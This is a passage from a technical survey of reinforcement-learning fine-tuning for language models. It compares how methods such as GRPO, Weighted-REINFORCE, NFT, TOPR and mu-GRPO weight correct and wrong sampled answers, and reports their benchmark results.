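Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets six right. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The positive advantages add up to +3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46. In the earlier example with only two right, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58, and the totals were the same. The advantages always sum to zero because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward.

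Weighted-REINFORCE doesn't balance them. Zhu and colleagues keep the fixed rewards of +1 and −1 and shrink the positive half of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W-REINFORCE}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so a correct answer counts a tenth as much as a wrong one. If six of eight answers are correct, the total weight is 0.6 for raising the probability of correct answers and 2 for lowering the probability of wrong ones. If two are correct, the totals are 0.2 and 6.

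This looks drastic, but on average it changes very little. The PSR and NSR losses differ only by a constant, so the weighted loss equals $1 + (1+\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$. With unlimited samples and very small steps, $\lambda$ would affect only the speed of training. In real training it affects how much the model learns from each sample. Rewards of +0.1 and −1 are the same as

$$1.1\,(r - 0.91)$$

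where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 0.91 acts as a baseline, and it suits a problem that the model solves 91% of the time. On such a problem a correct answer is no surprise, while a wrong one carries a lot of information. GRPO takes its baseline from the group's actual success rate, so it reaches the same ten-to-one weighting only when about ten answers in eleven are correct.

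Zhu and colleagues tested Weighted-REINFORCE on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alongside NSR, PPO and GRPO. On MATH, it solved 76.6% of problems on the first attempt, level with PPO, 0.3 points above GRPO and 0.9 above NSR. Within 256 attempts it solved 96.7%, 0.2 points below NSR and ahead of PPO and GRPO. A small amount of positive training thus recovered the first-attempt accuracy lost with NSR, with almost no loss of variety. On AIME 2025, it solved 17 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, one more than NSR and two more than GRPO. On AMC23, it solved 39 of the 40 problems, while NSR and the untrained model solved all 40.

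Weighted-REINFORCE also avoided the decline that NSR showed after hundreds of updates. Tang and colleagues independently tested it on the two models that NSR alone had damaged, and it beat both GRPO and DAPO on each. However, they evaluated each model every five steps and reported the best checkpoint, so their scores don't show whether training stayed stable to the end. In the ResRL experiments on Qwen3 models, Weighted-REINFORCE beat GRPO at two sizes and lost by a point at the third.

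### Sweeping the ratio on mathematics

Zhu and colleagues report no results for values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1, so their experiments don't show whether 0.1 is a good choice. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the advantages of either the correct or the wrong answers multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. More weight on correct answers made the training reward rise faster but lowered entropy and shortened the answers. More weight on wrong answers had the opposite effects. Accuracy on held-out problems was best with a positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5, where wrong answers count twice as much as correct ones. The nearest ratios they tried were 0.2 and 1, so the optimum could lie anywhere between those.

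In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training depended mainly on the ratio between the weights given to correct and wrong answers. Doubling the weight of correct answers gave similar training curves to halving the weight of wrong ones. This is probably because they used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying both weights by the same number changes little.

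Tang and colleagues' 0.5 and Zhu and colleagues' 0.1 are on different scales. Tang and colleagues rescaled advantages that GRPO-style normalisation had already balanced, so at a ratio of 0.5 the total upward push on right answers is half the total downward push on wrong ones for every problem. In Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE, the upward total is 30% of the downward total when six of eight answers are right, and 3% when two are.

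Unequal weights on normalised advantages also change which problems influence the model most. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$. Averaged over many samples, the update raises $p$ with a strength proportional to

$$w^+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + w^-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the weights of correct and wrong answers. With equal weights, problems that the model solves 25% and 75% of the time have the same strength, 2.3. If wrong answers count double, the strengths become 2.9 and 4.0. Training then concentrates on problems that the model already solves fairly often, so the best ratio may depend on how hard the training problems are.

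### A different optimum on medical questions

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, ran a similar sweep on open-ended medical questions in Chinese, whose answers no program can check. They trained Qwen3-8B on two data sets, RJUA (urology cases) and CMD (patients' questions to doctors in five departments). The reward combined an answer's format, its word overlap with a reference answer, its relevance as scored by a ranking model and the quality of its reasoning as scored by a language model. The model wrote four answers to each question. Answers at or above the group's mean reward counted as positive and the rest as negative, so the same answer could be positive or negative depending on the other three.

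The scores below average word overlap and relevance, each measured both for a typical answer and for the best of eight.

| Weight on better answers | Weight on worse answers | RJUA | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.635 | 0.457 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.508 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.661 | 0.518 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.627 | 0.517 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.662 | 0.521 |
| Adaptive (EAPO) | 1 | 0.664 | 0.516 |

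A ratio of 0.2 worked best on RJUA, while training on the worse answers alone worked best on CMD. Small gaps in the table mean little, though. Zeng and colleagues also list a GRPO baseline with both weights set to 1, which should match the third row, but it scored 0.655 and 0.503. On RJUA, the score at 0.05 is lower than at both 0 and 0.1, which is also hard to explain except by chance.

The choice of measure matters more. These averages leave out a language model's rating of the reasoning and its clinical credibility. On CMD, training on worse answers alone scored 0.544 on that rating, compared with 0.649 for GRPO and 0.783 for training on better answers alone. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the rating with the typical-answer scores for overlap and relevance, training on worse answers alone scored 0.510, and the other two methods tied at 0.539. The best-scoring setting in the table would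 be a poor choice for anyone who cared mostly about sound medical reasoning.

EAPO itself adjusts the weight during training. It fixes the weight of worse answers and sets the weight of better ones to

$$w_t^+ = w_0\,\frac{H_t}{H_0}$$

within the limits 0 and 2, where $H_t$ is the policy's current entropy, $H_0$ its entropy at the start and $w_0$ normally 0.2. If entropy halves, the weight falls to 0.1, which slows the narrowing of the model's outputs. If entropy doubles, the weight rises to 0.4.

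Zeng and colleagues claim in their abstract that EAPO consistently outperforms fixed weights, but the best fixed weight beat it on both data sets. EAPO's real advantage is that a poor starting weight does less harm than a poor fixed weight. Across three fixed weights from 0.05 to 0.2, word overlap on RJUA ranged from 0.263 to 0.337. When EAPO started from the same three values, it ranged only from 0.319 to 0.330. EAPO also had the best average on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though Zeng and colleagues compared it with only one intermediate weight on that model. Training on worse answers alone beat GRPO on Qwen3-8B but came last on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

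### Likely and unlikely tokens

Weights can also differ between tokens in the same answer. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of the most or least likely fifth of tokens by 5 or 0.2. They found that penalising likely tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, while penalising unlikely ones lowered it. Rewarding these tokens in correct answers had the opposite effects.

A single step on the earlier four-token distribution reproduces all four results. Its entropy before the step is 0.95 nats.

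| Token in the sampled answer | Entropy after a penalty | Entropy after a reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.60) | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| D (probability 0.02) | 0.79 | 1.16 |

Penalising A moves probability to its nearest rival, B, which evens out the distribution. Penalising D moves probability to A, which was already ahead.

Tang and colleagues also selected tokens by entropy instead of probability, and found that heavier penalties at low-entropy positions made entropy fall faster. One might expect the opposite, since most tokens sampled at such positions are likely ones. A possible explanation is that the penalty has almost no effect on a sampled token with a probability of 0.99, but nearly its full effect on a rare token at the same position, which shifts probability towards the most likely token.

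A3PO puts extra weight on the two kinds of token that keep entropy up: the least likely fifth in correct answers and the most likely fifth in wrong answers. It doubles these tokens' advantages at first, then lowers the multiplier by 0.005 per step, so the weights return to normal after 200 of the 300 steps. The extra weight has to fade because heavier penalties on wrong answers widen the gap between the probabilities that the sampling and training programs compute, which can make training collapse.

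The table gives average scores over three mathematics tests, a science test and a programming test.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

In A3PO, giving extra weight to well-chosen tokens in correct answers helped as much as penalising confident mistakes more heavily. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.3 on the three mathematics tests with DAPO and 53.2 with A3PO. Removing the extra weight on wrong answers lowered A3PO's score to 50.8, as did removing the extra weight on correct answers. Keeping both weights at their starting values throughout training gave 51.8.

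### Groups with no correct answer

When every answer in a group is wrong, changing the ratio doesn't help GRPO, because every advantage is zero. In an experiment with 16 answers per problem, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45% of groups had no correct answers early in training, and about 35% had none at the end. Generating these answers takes as much computation as generating any others.

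*NGRPO* (2025) solves this by adding an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation. The model never writes or trains on this answer, which only shifts the statistics. If all eight real answers are wrong, the mean becomes one ninth and each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.33. If one of the eight is right, the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76 and that of each wrong answer changes from −0.35 to −0.50. (These figures use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation from the earlier examples.)

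NGRPO therefore also changes the balance in groups that contain correct answers. With $c$ correct answers, the upward total divided by the downward total is $c/(c+1)$ for any group size, unless every answer is correct. The next table compares this ratio with those of the other methods for groups of eight.

| Correct answers | GRPO | GRPO with wrong answers doubled | Weighted-REINFORCE | NGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
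| 0 | No update | No update | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

NGRPO puts more weight on wrong answers when correct ones are scarce, but much less than Weighted-REINFORCE does. With one correct answer, its ratio happens to match the best one in Tang and colleagues' sweep.

When every answer in a group is wrong, NGRPO penalises them all equally. LENS, the method in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, instead gives larger penalties to mistakes the model was more confident in. Tang and colleagues' entropy results give some reason to prefer LENS's weighting, which could also partly offset NSR's slowness to correct confident mistakes.

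Neither method distinguishes hard problems, where penalising failures can help, from hopeless ones, such as the logic puzzles on which NSR made no progress. Sixteen failures in a row are common on both kinds, occurring 44% of the time when the model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and 98% of the time when it has a 0.1% chance.

### Turning wrong answers into a supervised loss

Balanced weights like GRPO's also follow from an argument that doesn't start from reinforcement learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, treat the model that wrote the answers as a mixture:

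$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = p\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the success rate on the problem, $\pi^+$ the distribution of the model's correct answers and $\pi^-$ the distribution of its wrong ones. The goal is a model that samples from $\pi^+$. If the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of $\pi^+$, the equation can be solved for $\pi^-$, so every policy implies a distribution of wrong answers. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) applies the ordinary SFT loss to that implied distribution. Making a sampled wrong answer more likely under it requires making the answer less likely under the policy. The loss on a wrong answer is

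$$-\log\frac{1-p\,q}{1-p}, \qquad q = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

and on a correct answer it is $-\log q$. In practice NFT applies both to individual tokens.

Suppose the model solves a problem a quarter of the time. NFT's loss on a wrong answer starts at zero and falls to −0.15 if the answer becomes half as likely. It can't fall below −0.29 even if the answer's probability reaches zero, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit. NFT's loss would become infinite if the wrong answer became four times as likely as before, so NFT caps the penalty.

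In NFT, a wrong answer's weight relative to a correct one's is $p/(1-p)$ at the start of an update, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts the model solves. The ratio is one third when the model solves a quarter of its attempts and 3 when it solves three quarters, so correct and wrong answers get equal total weight, as in GRPO. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight for each problem, NFT and GRPO have exactly the same gradient when training is fully on-policy. The gradients differ only after the policy has moved, because GRPO's clipping removes the downward push on a token abruptly, while NFT reduces it gradually. Like GRPO, NFT gets no gradient from a group in which every answer is wrong, because the loss on a wrong answer is zero for any policy when $p$ is zero.

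Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is NFT without the wrong answers, so comparing the two shows what the wrong answers add. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | NFT | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | – | 59.9 |

Training on wrong answers raised the smaller model's score by 3.4 points and the larger model's by 6.4. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that negative feedback matters more in larger models, but the models also differ in their earlier training, since only the smaller one specialises in mathematics.

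They estimate that correct answers alone supplied about 80% of the best gain at 32 billion parameters. This can be consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result that wrong answers alone produced about 95% of GRPO's improvement on MATH, because the two halves of the loss have the same average gradient. Either half can supply most of the gain alone, so the shares don't need to add up to 100%.

NFT's experiments also give a reason not to weight wrong answers too heavily. NFT caps how strongly training penalises a wrong token that has become more likely since sampling, and accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues raised the cap. KTO also worked better when it left such outputs alone. Giving hard problems more weight did help, whereas counting wrong answers double in GRPO has the opposite effect.

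### Opposing pushes on shared tokens

GRPO's balance may have another benefit, which depends on what correct and wrong answers have in common. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their answer's advantage. Tokens in correct answers became less likely about as often as tokens in wrong answers did. These reversals mostly stopped when the researchers trained on correct answers alone, so the cause had to lie in the interaction between correct and wrong answers.

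Like ResRL's analysis, this analysis measures how one token's update affects another by the inner product of the two tokens' gradients. For two occurrences of the same token, with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the part that depends on the output probabilities is $(1-p)(1-p')$. This is 0.49 if both probabilities are 0.3, and 0.0025 if both are 0.95. For different tokens, it is usually close to zero. Updates therefore affect each other mainly when they involve the same token and the model was unsure about it each time.

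GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Cheng and colleagues propose that the pushes from correct and wrong answers cancel on tokens that appear at the same rate in both, leaving a net push mainly on the tokens that distinguish them. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. A phrase that appears once in every answer then receives a total push of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. A phrase that appears once in each correct answer and in only two of the wrong ones receives about +2.3.

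Several measurements support this account. Training on correct answers alone mostly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, while GRPO shifted the increases towards words that connect steps of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also estimated each token's value by letting the model finish the answer many times with and without the token. In both correct and wrong answers, tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher estimated values than those it had made less likely. Performance dropped substantially when correct and wrong answers went into separate updates.

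ResRL treated the same interference as damage and tried to shield correct answers from it. In both accounts, shared tokens should receive little net push, but the accounts differ on whether GRPO already achieves this. With few samples per problem, the pushes cancel only approximately. Cheng and colleagues found that the difference in value between boosted and suppressed tokens grew as they sampled more answers.

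Common training code can break the cancellation by splitting a group's answers at random across several updates. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues kept all answers to a problem in the same update and waited until a batch contained enough answers of each kind. Together, these changes raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 49.1 to 50.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 31.9 to 36.1 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the average rose from 37.8 to 45.0, but ordinary GRPO had collapsed in that run. The collapse may have had other causes, since Cheng and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, twice the maximum that Tang and colleagues give for this model.

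Unequal weights also disturb the cancellation. Under Weighted-REINFORCE, the phrase that appears in all eight answers receives a net push of −5.8 instead of zero. With fresh samples, this adds noise but does no systematic harm, because a uniform penalty on everything the model writes averages out to zero. The penalty no longer averages out when the answers come from a slightly older policy. This fits Tang and colleagues' evidence that heavy penalties are harmless early on but become risky if they last.

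### Why the best ratio changes

In both sweeps, the best setting gave wrong answers more weight than correct ones, and a heavy weight on correct answers lowered entropy and shortened the outputs. This evidence comes only from Qwen models training on answers they had recently written. KTO, which trains on a fixed data set, usually works best when good outputs have at least as much total weight as bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the best weight also depends on the age of the samples.

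The sweeps also gave different results on which answers raise the reward faster. In mathematics, extra weight on correct answers sped up the rise in training reward, but on the medical questions, training on worse answers alone raised the reward faster than training on better answers alone. This may be partly because a wrong answer in mathematics is wrong regardless of the other samples, while a negative sample in Zeng and colleagues' data is only below average for its group and may be a perfectly good answer.

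The right weight also depends on how often the model succeeds. It learns more from wrong answers when most attempts succeed, and more from correct answers when almost all attempts fail. In the second case, a fixed ratio of 0.1 gives the rare correct answer very little weight. A model often goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a single training run, and a problem set of mixed difficulty contains both cases at once.

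The best ratio also depends on how people will use the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PSR had the best first-attempt score on AIME 2025 but tied for the worst score at 256 attempts, so a user who takes one answer and a user who can check hundreds would choose different weights. Tang and colleagues ran their sweep only on this model, which improved under NSR alone. The best ratio could well be closer to 1 for the two models that NSR damaged.

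## Which rejected outputs teach the most

If every wrong answer gets the same weight, a solution with one dropped minus sign counts as much as a page of gibberish, though a model may learn far more from one than from the other. Researchers have compared rejected outputs by how close they come to a correct answer and by who wrote them, which matters because a model is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than someone else's.

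### Near misses on multiple-choice tests

In 1970 the computer scientist Patrick Winston pointed out that near misses, examples that almost fit a concept, are valuable for learning that concept. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested whether near misses also help language models in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*

Their method, Likra, never pushes an answer down. They fine-tune two copies of the same model with ordinary SFT, one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on wrong answers. To choose among the options $a$ for a question $q$, they subtract one log-probability from the other:

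$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi^{+}(a \mid q) - \log \pi^{-}(a \mid q)$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the copy trained on correct answers and $\pi^{-}$ the copy trained on wrong ones. One of their questions asks what a flower can become. Suppose the first copy gives "a fruit" a log-probability of −1.0 and "a leaf" −0.9, so it would choose the leaf by itself. If the second copy gives them −1.6 and −0.7, the scores are +0.6 and −0.2, and Likra chooses the fruit.

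The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short text.

| Model | Test | Before training | SFT on correct answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
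| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement came early. On ARC-Challenge, going from 64 to 128 wrong answers raised Mistral's accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers in SFT added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that during a critical phase, a negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as a positive one. Replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the untrained model made little difference. A model can't learn much science from a few hundred wrong answers, so they argue that it already contained the knowledge it needed but gave too much probability to plausible wrong answers.

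Of the three sources of wrong answers tested, wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other science questions. Even HellaSwag endings unrelated to the questions raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66.3% for SFT.

The tenfold figure should be read with some caution. Before training, the two copies are identical, so every option scores zero and Likra can only guess. Part of the steep rise may be recovery from that starting point, though this doesn't affect the final accuracies. Also, because the training and test questions come from the same benchmark, the copy trained on wrong answers may learn how test writers phrase wrong options. That would favour near misses over other text even if they taught the model nothing more about science.

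These results also provide little evidence about ordinary text generation. A model writing an answer has no list of options to score, and Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that the two-copy design makes it hard to generate text. They suggest using the design to check candidate answers or detect hallucinations. Because both copies learn by raising probabilities, the experiment avoids the squeezing effect and the other side effects of lowering an output's probability.

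Those side effects could be worst for rejected outputs that are nearly correct. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with DPO, preferred outputs lost the most probability when the model represented the two outputs in a pair similarly. A nearly correct solution shares most of its steps with a correct one, so penalizing the whole solution mainly penalizes good steps.

### Cutting a wrong solution at the fatal step

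A negative example is more precise if it ends where the solution goes wrong. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new math problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on them. The fine-tuned models then attempted the same problems.

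The researchers took eight wrong solutions to a problem and had the model finish each one several times from every step. They used these completions to estimate the model's chance, after each step, of reaching the correct answer at least once in five tries. They then cut each solution after the first step with the lowest chance. If the chances after five steps are 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, the rejected output consists of the first three steps. DPO then trains the model to prefer the known correct solution to this fragment.

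Whether DPO helped depended on the choice of negative examples. Pairing correct and wrong solutions at random gave no improvement over SFT, even after tuning $\beta$. Pairing solutions whose wording differed the most helped somewhat. Cutting wrong solutions off at the step that made them fail worked as well as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions matched SFT on only twice as many.

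The eightfold figure makes the improvement sound larger than it is, because adding data reduces errors slowly in this setting. Setlur and colleagues estimate that the error rate after SFT falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. By that estimate, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also needs fewer problems but doesn't reduce computation, since the model has to generate many completions from each step of every wrong solution.

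Part of the benefit comes from correcting habits that the model picks up from *correct* solutions. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives another $45. The model's solution doubles 100 to get 200 for no reason, then halves 100, subtracts 45 and gives the correct answer, 5. A program that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and SFT then trains the model to repeat the useless step. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions with such steps deliberately added, it did worse than one trained only on the original data, but training it further on the cut solutions raised its accuracy by more than 6%. They also cut correct solutions at their weakest steps and used the fragments as negative examples, which lowered the error rate on MATH further.

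Cutting off a rejected solution after its mistake stops DPO from lowering the probability of the later steps, but DPO still lowers the probability of the good steps before the mistake. The preferred solution may start differently, so training on it may not offset that effect. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on individual steps is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, the change it causes in the chance of success. The proof assumes that both outputs in a pair share the same opening, so it describes most of their experiments only approximately.

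Wrong answers also stop being informative if the model has memorised its training problems. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a simple puzzle, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, in which only the first step from the centre is hard to predict. Negative training sharply lowered the test error when it began from an early checkpoint, but from a heavily overtrained one it did no better than further SFT. The overtrained model had memorised the right first step for the training puzzles, so its attempts at them no longer showed that it couldn't solve new ones.

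### The model's own mistakes and other people's

Setlur and colleagues drew their wrong solutions from the model they were training. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, from earlier in 2024, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues asked when training needs the model's own samples and when it needs a *negative gradient*, their term for an update that lowers the probability of some outputs.

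One study used artificial rewards to control how often the starting model already wrote the best outputs. In one task, the shortest reply earned the highest reward. The starting model rarely wrote very short replies, so training had to make them much more likely. Methods that learned from fresh samples improved faster on this task and reached higher rewards than the same methods with older samples. In another task, replies of average length earned the most. The model already wrote many of these, and the age of the samples made little difference. Fresher samples also helped in a more realistic test, in which Pythia-1.4B learned simulated human preferences.

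Among methods that learn from fixed data, those that push down the probability of rejected outputs, such as DPO, generally beat those that only raise the probability of good outputs. The advantage was greatest when the best outputs were unlikely under the starting model. Tajwar and colleagues explain that methods without this downward push spread probability over all the good outputs in the data, whereas a downward push lets the model concentrate quickly on a few of them. Combining fresh samples with a downward push worked better than using either alone.

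Later work found exceptions. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* compared DPO on fixed outputs with DPO on outputs from the model in training. The model's own outputs were three times as effective as the fixed ones for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper's explanation is that alignment has two stages, and in the first a model benefits more from diverse data than from its own samples. This fits a limit of any method based on the model's own attempts, which is that comparing them reveals little if they are all similar.

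A model can also learn from another model's mistakes. Developers often train small reasoning models on solutions from a stronger "teacher" model, and usually discard the wrong ones. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), a method that uses them. REDI starts with SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, then trains on correct and wrong solutions together, using a simple objective modelled on REINFORCE. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on 131,000 solutions from the public Open-R1 data set scored 83.1% on MATH-500. This matched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size trained on 800,000 proprietary solutions.

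REDI's objective also outperformed DPO and SimPO in this setting, which is surprising because plain REINFORCE weights each answer only by its reward, so the push on a wrong solution doesn't weaken as the solution becomes unlikely. Squeezing should be a particular risk with text from another model. The first stage may reduce that risk, because SFT on the teacher's correct solutions makes the teacher's style more likely, including much of the wording in its wrong solutions. Ren and Sutherland's remedy for DPO, SFT on the rejected outputs themselves, worked on the same principle.

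Matching DeepSeek's model is weaker evidence that wrong solutions help, because the two models also learned from different correct solutions. The comparison with DPO and SimPO is more direct, but it shows which objective makes the best use of the teacher's mistakes, not how much those mistakes add to SFT.

### Why old mistakes become dangerous

A model's own wrong answers also become off-policy if training continues long enough without new samples. With fresh sampling, a wrong answer would drop out of the training data once it became unlikely, but training on fixed data keeps lowering its probability even after the model has stopped generating it.

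In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trace the resulting collapse to the loss. With rewards of +1 and −1 on fixed data, REINFORCE trains the model to match the distribution of the correct answers and to move as far as possible from the wrong ones. Moving away from the wrong answers has no end point, as in gradient ascent. They argue that the usual safeguards, such as stopping early or adding a KL penalty, work by partly ignoring the wrong answers.

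Their method, TOPR, reduces the weight of a wrong answer as the model becomes less likely to write it. One step moves the parameters along

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answers, usually the policy at the start of training. Correct answers always have a weight of 1, as in SFT. A wrong answer also starts at 1. Its weight is 0.5 once the answer is half as likely as it was, and about 0.00005 after a fall of 10 nats. NPO with $\beta = 1$ behaves almost the same way, with twice that weight at −10 nats. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight must be able to shrink all the way to zero. If it stopped at any positive minimum, however small, the objective would again have no limit.

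"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" tests its method, TOPR, on answers that Llama 3 8B had written in advance, 16 for each GSM8K training problem. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed until most of its outputs were degenerate. PPO soon stopped improving because its clipping removed most of the data once the policy had changed. DPO did better, but TOPR clearly beat all three. Training only on the correct answers was stable but gave much lower accuracy than TOPR.

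Some of what the model learned from its wrong answers was formatting, so part of TOPR's lead on GSM8K doesn't reflect better arithmetic. The checking program counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the phrase "The answer is", and TOPR was the only one of the four methods that greatly reduced such failures.

Without the cap of 1 on the weight, a wrong answer that has become more likely could get a very large weight. The uncapped version did as well as TOPR under the default settings, which limit the size of each update. With that limit loosened and wrong answers making up 60% of the data, the uncapped version raised the share of bad outputs from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model. A similar limit had also helped KTO and NFT.

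Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between correct and wrong answers. They subtracted a constant $c$ from every reward, which gives each correct answer a weight of $1-c$ and each wrong one $1+c$. In a data set with equal numbers of both, $c = 0.6$ leaves correct answers with 20% of the total weight. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was highest when this share was between 10% and 20%. On GSM8K, it made little difference whether correct answers made up 10% or 50% of the data before weighting.

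KTO's recommended weights, which favour good outputs, conflict with this result less than they seem to. TOPR's wrong answers lose weight as training proceeds, so their real share of the updates is smaller than 80% or 90%. They also came from the model being trained, whereas KTO often trains on outputs from people or other models.

Le Roux and colleagues applied the same preference for variety among wrong answers in a sampling rule. They named it after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. They sampled 64 answers to each problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. After several rounds of training, accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The rule helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model seldom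 succeeded and every correct answer was valuable.

### A warning sign before collapse

Most developers avoid training on old answers by sampling new ones often. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) report in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* that GRPO typically makes about four updates on each batch. Switching between sampling and training takes time, so they tested making 1,024 updates on the same batch.

With GRPO's usual clipping, training was stable but soon levelled off, because more and more tokens fell outside the permitted range and no longer contributed to updates. With much looser clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned quickly at first, but then its training collapsed. Before the collapse, tokens in wrong answers had become much less likely under the new model than under the old model that generated them. In stable runs, the average ratio of new to old probability for these tokens stayed close to one.

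Tian and colleagues marked every token in a wrong answer whose probability had dropped below a tiny fraction of its original value, such as one ten-thousandth. Leaving the tokens after the first marked one out of the updates prevented the collapse, but leaving out only the marked tokens did not, so the tokens whose probability fell furthest were not the main cause of the damage.

Suppose token 100 of a 500-token wrong answer has become 10,000 times less likely since the answer was sampled, while the other tokens are about as likely as before. The current model will almost never write the first 100 tokens, so training it on what follows them has little benefit. But GRPO uses a separate probability ratio for each token, so it still pushes down the remaining 400 at nearly full strength. TOPR would avoid this because it weights the update by the ratio for the whole answer, which is about 0.0001.

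μ-GRPO, the method based on this diagnosis, drops a whole wrong answer if any of its tokens crosses the threshold, but doesn't apply this rule to correct answers. It uses four rounds of sampling for 4,096 updates, whereas GRPO with four updates per batch uses 1,024 rounds. On mathematics, it matched or beat GRPO's average accuracy for four of five models and made training 1.53 times as fast on average. Old wrong answers therefore remain useful for a long time if the current model could still plausibly write them.

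### Wrong answers the model is sure of

Fresh wrong answers can also destabilise training. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, ran GRPO with one update per batch, so that every answer came from the current policy. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved and then collapsed. GRPO's clipping couldn't prevent the collapse, because it acts only once the policy differs from the one that generated the answers.

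They blame answers that the model already finds very likely. Changing a token's probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the policy, measured by KL divergence, by at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$
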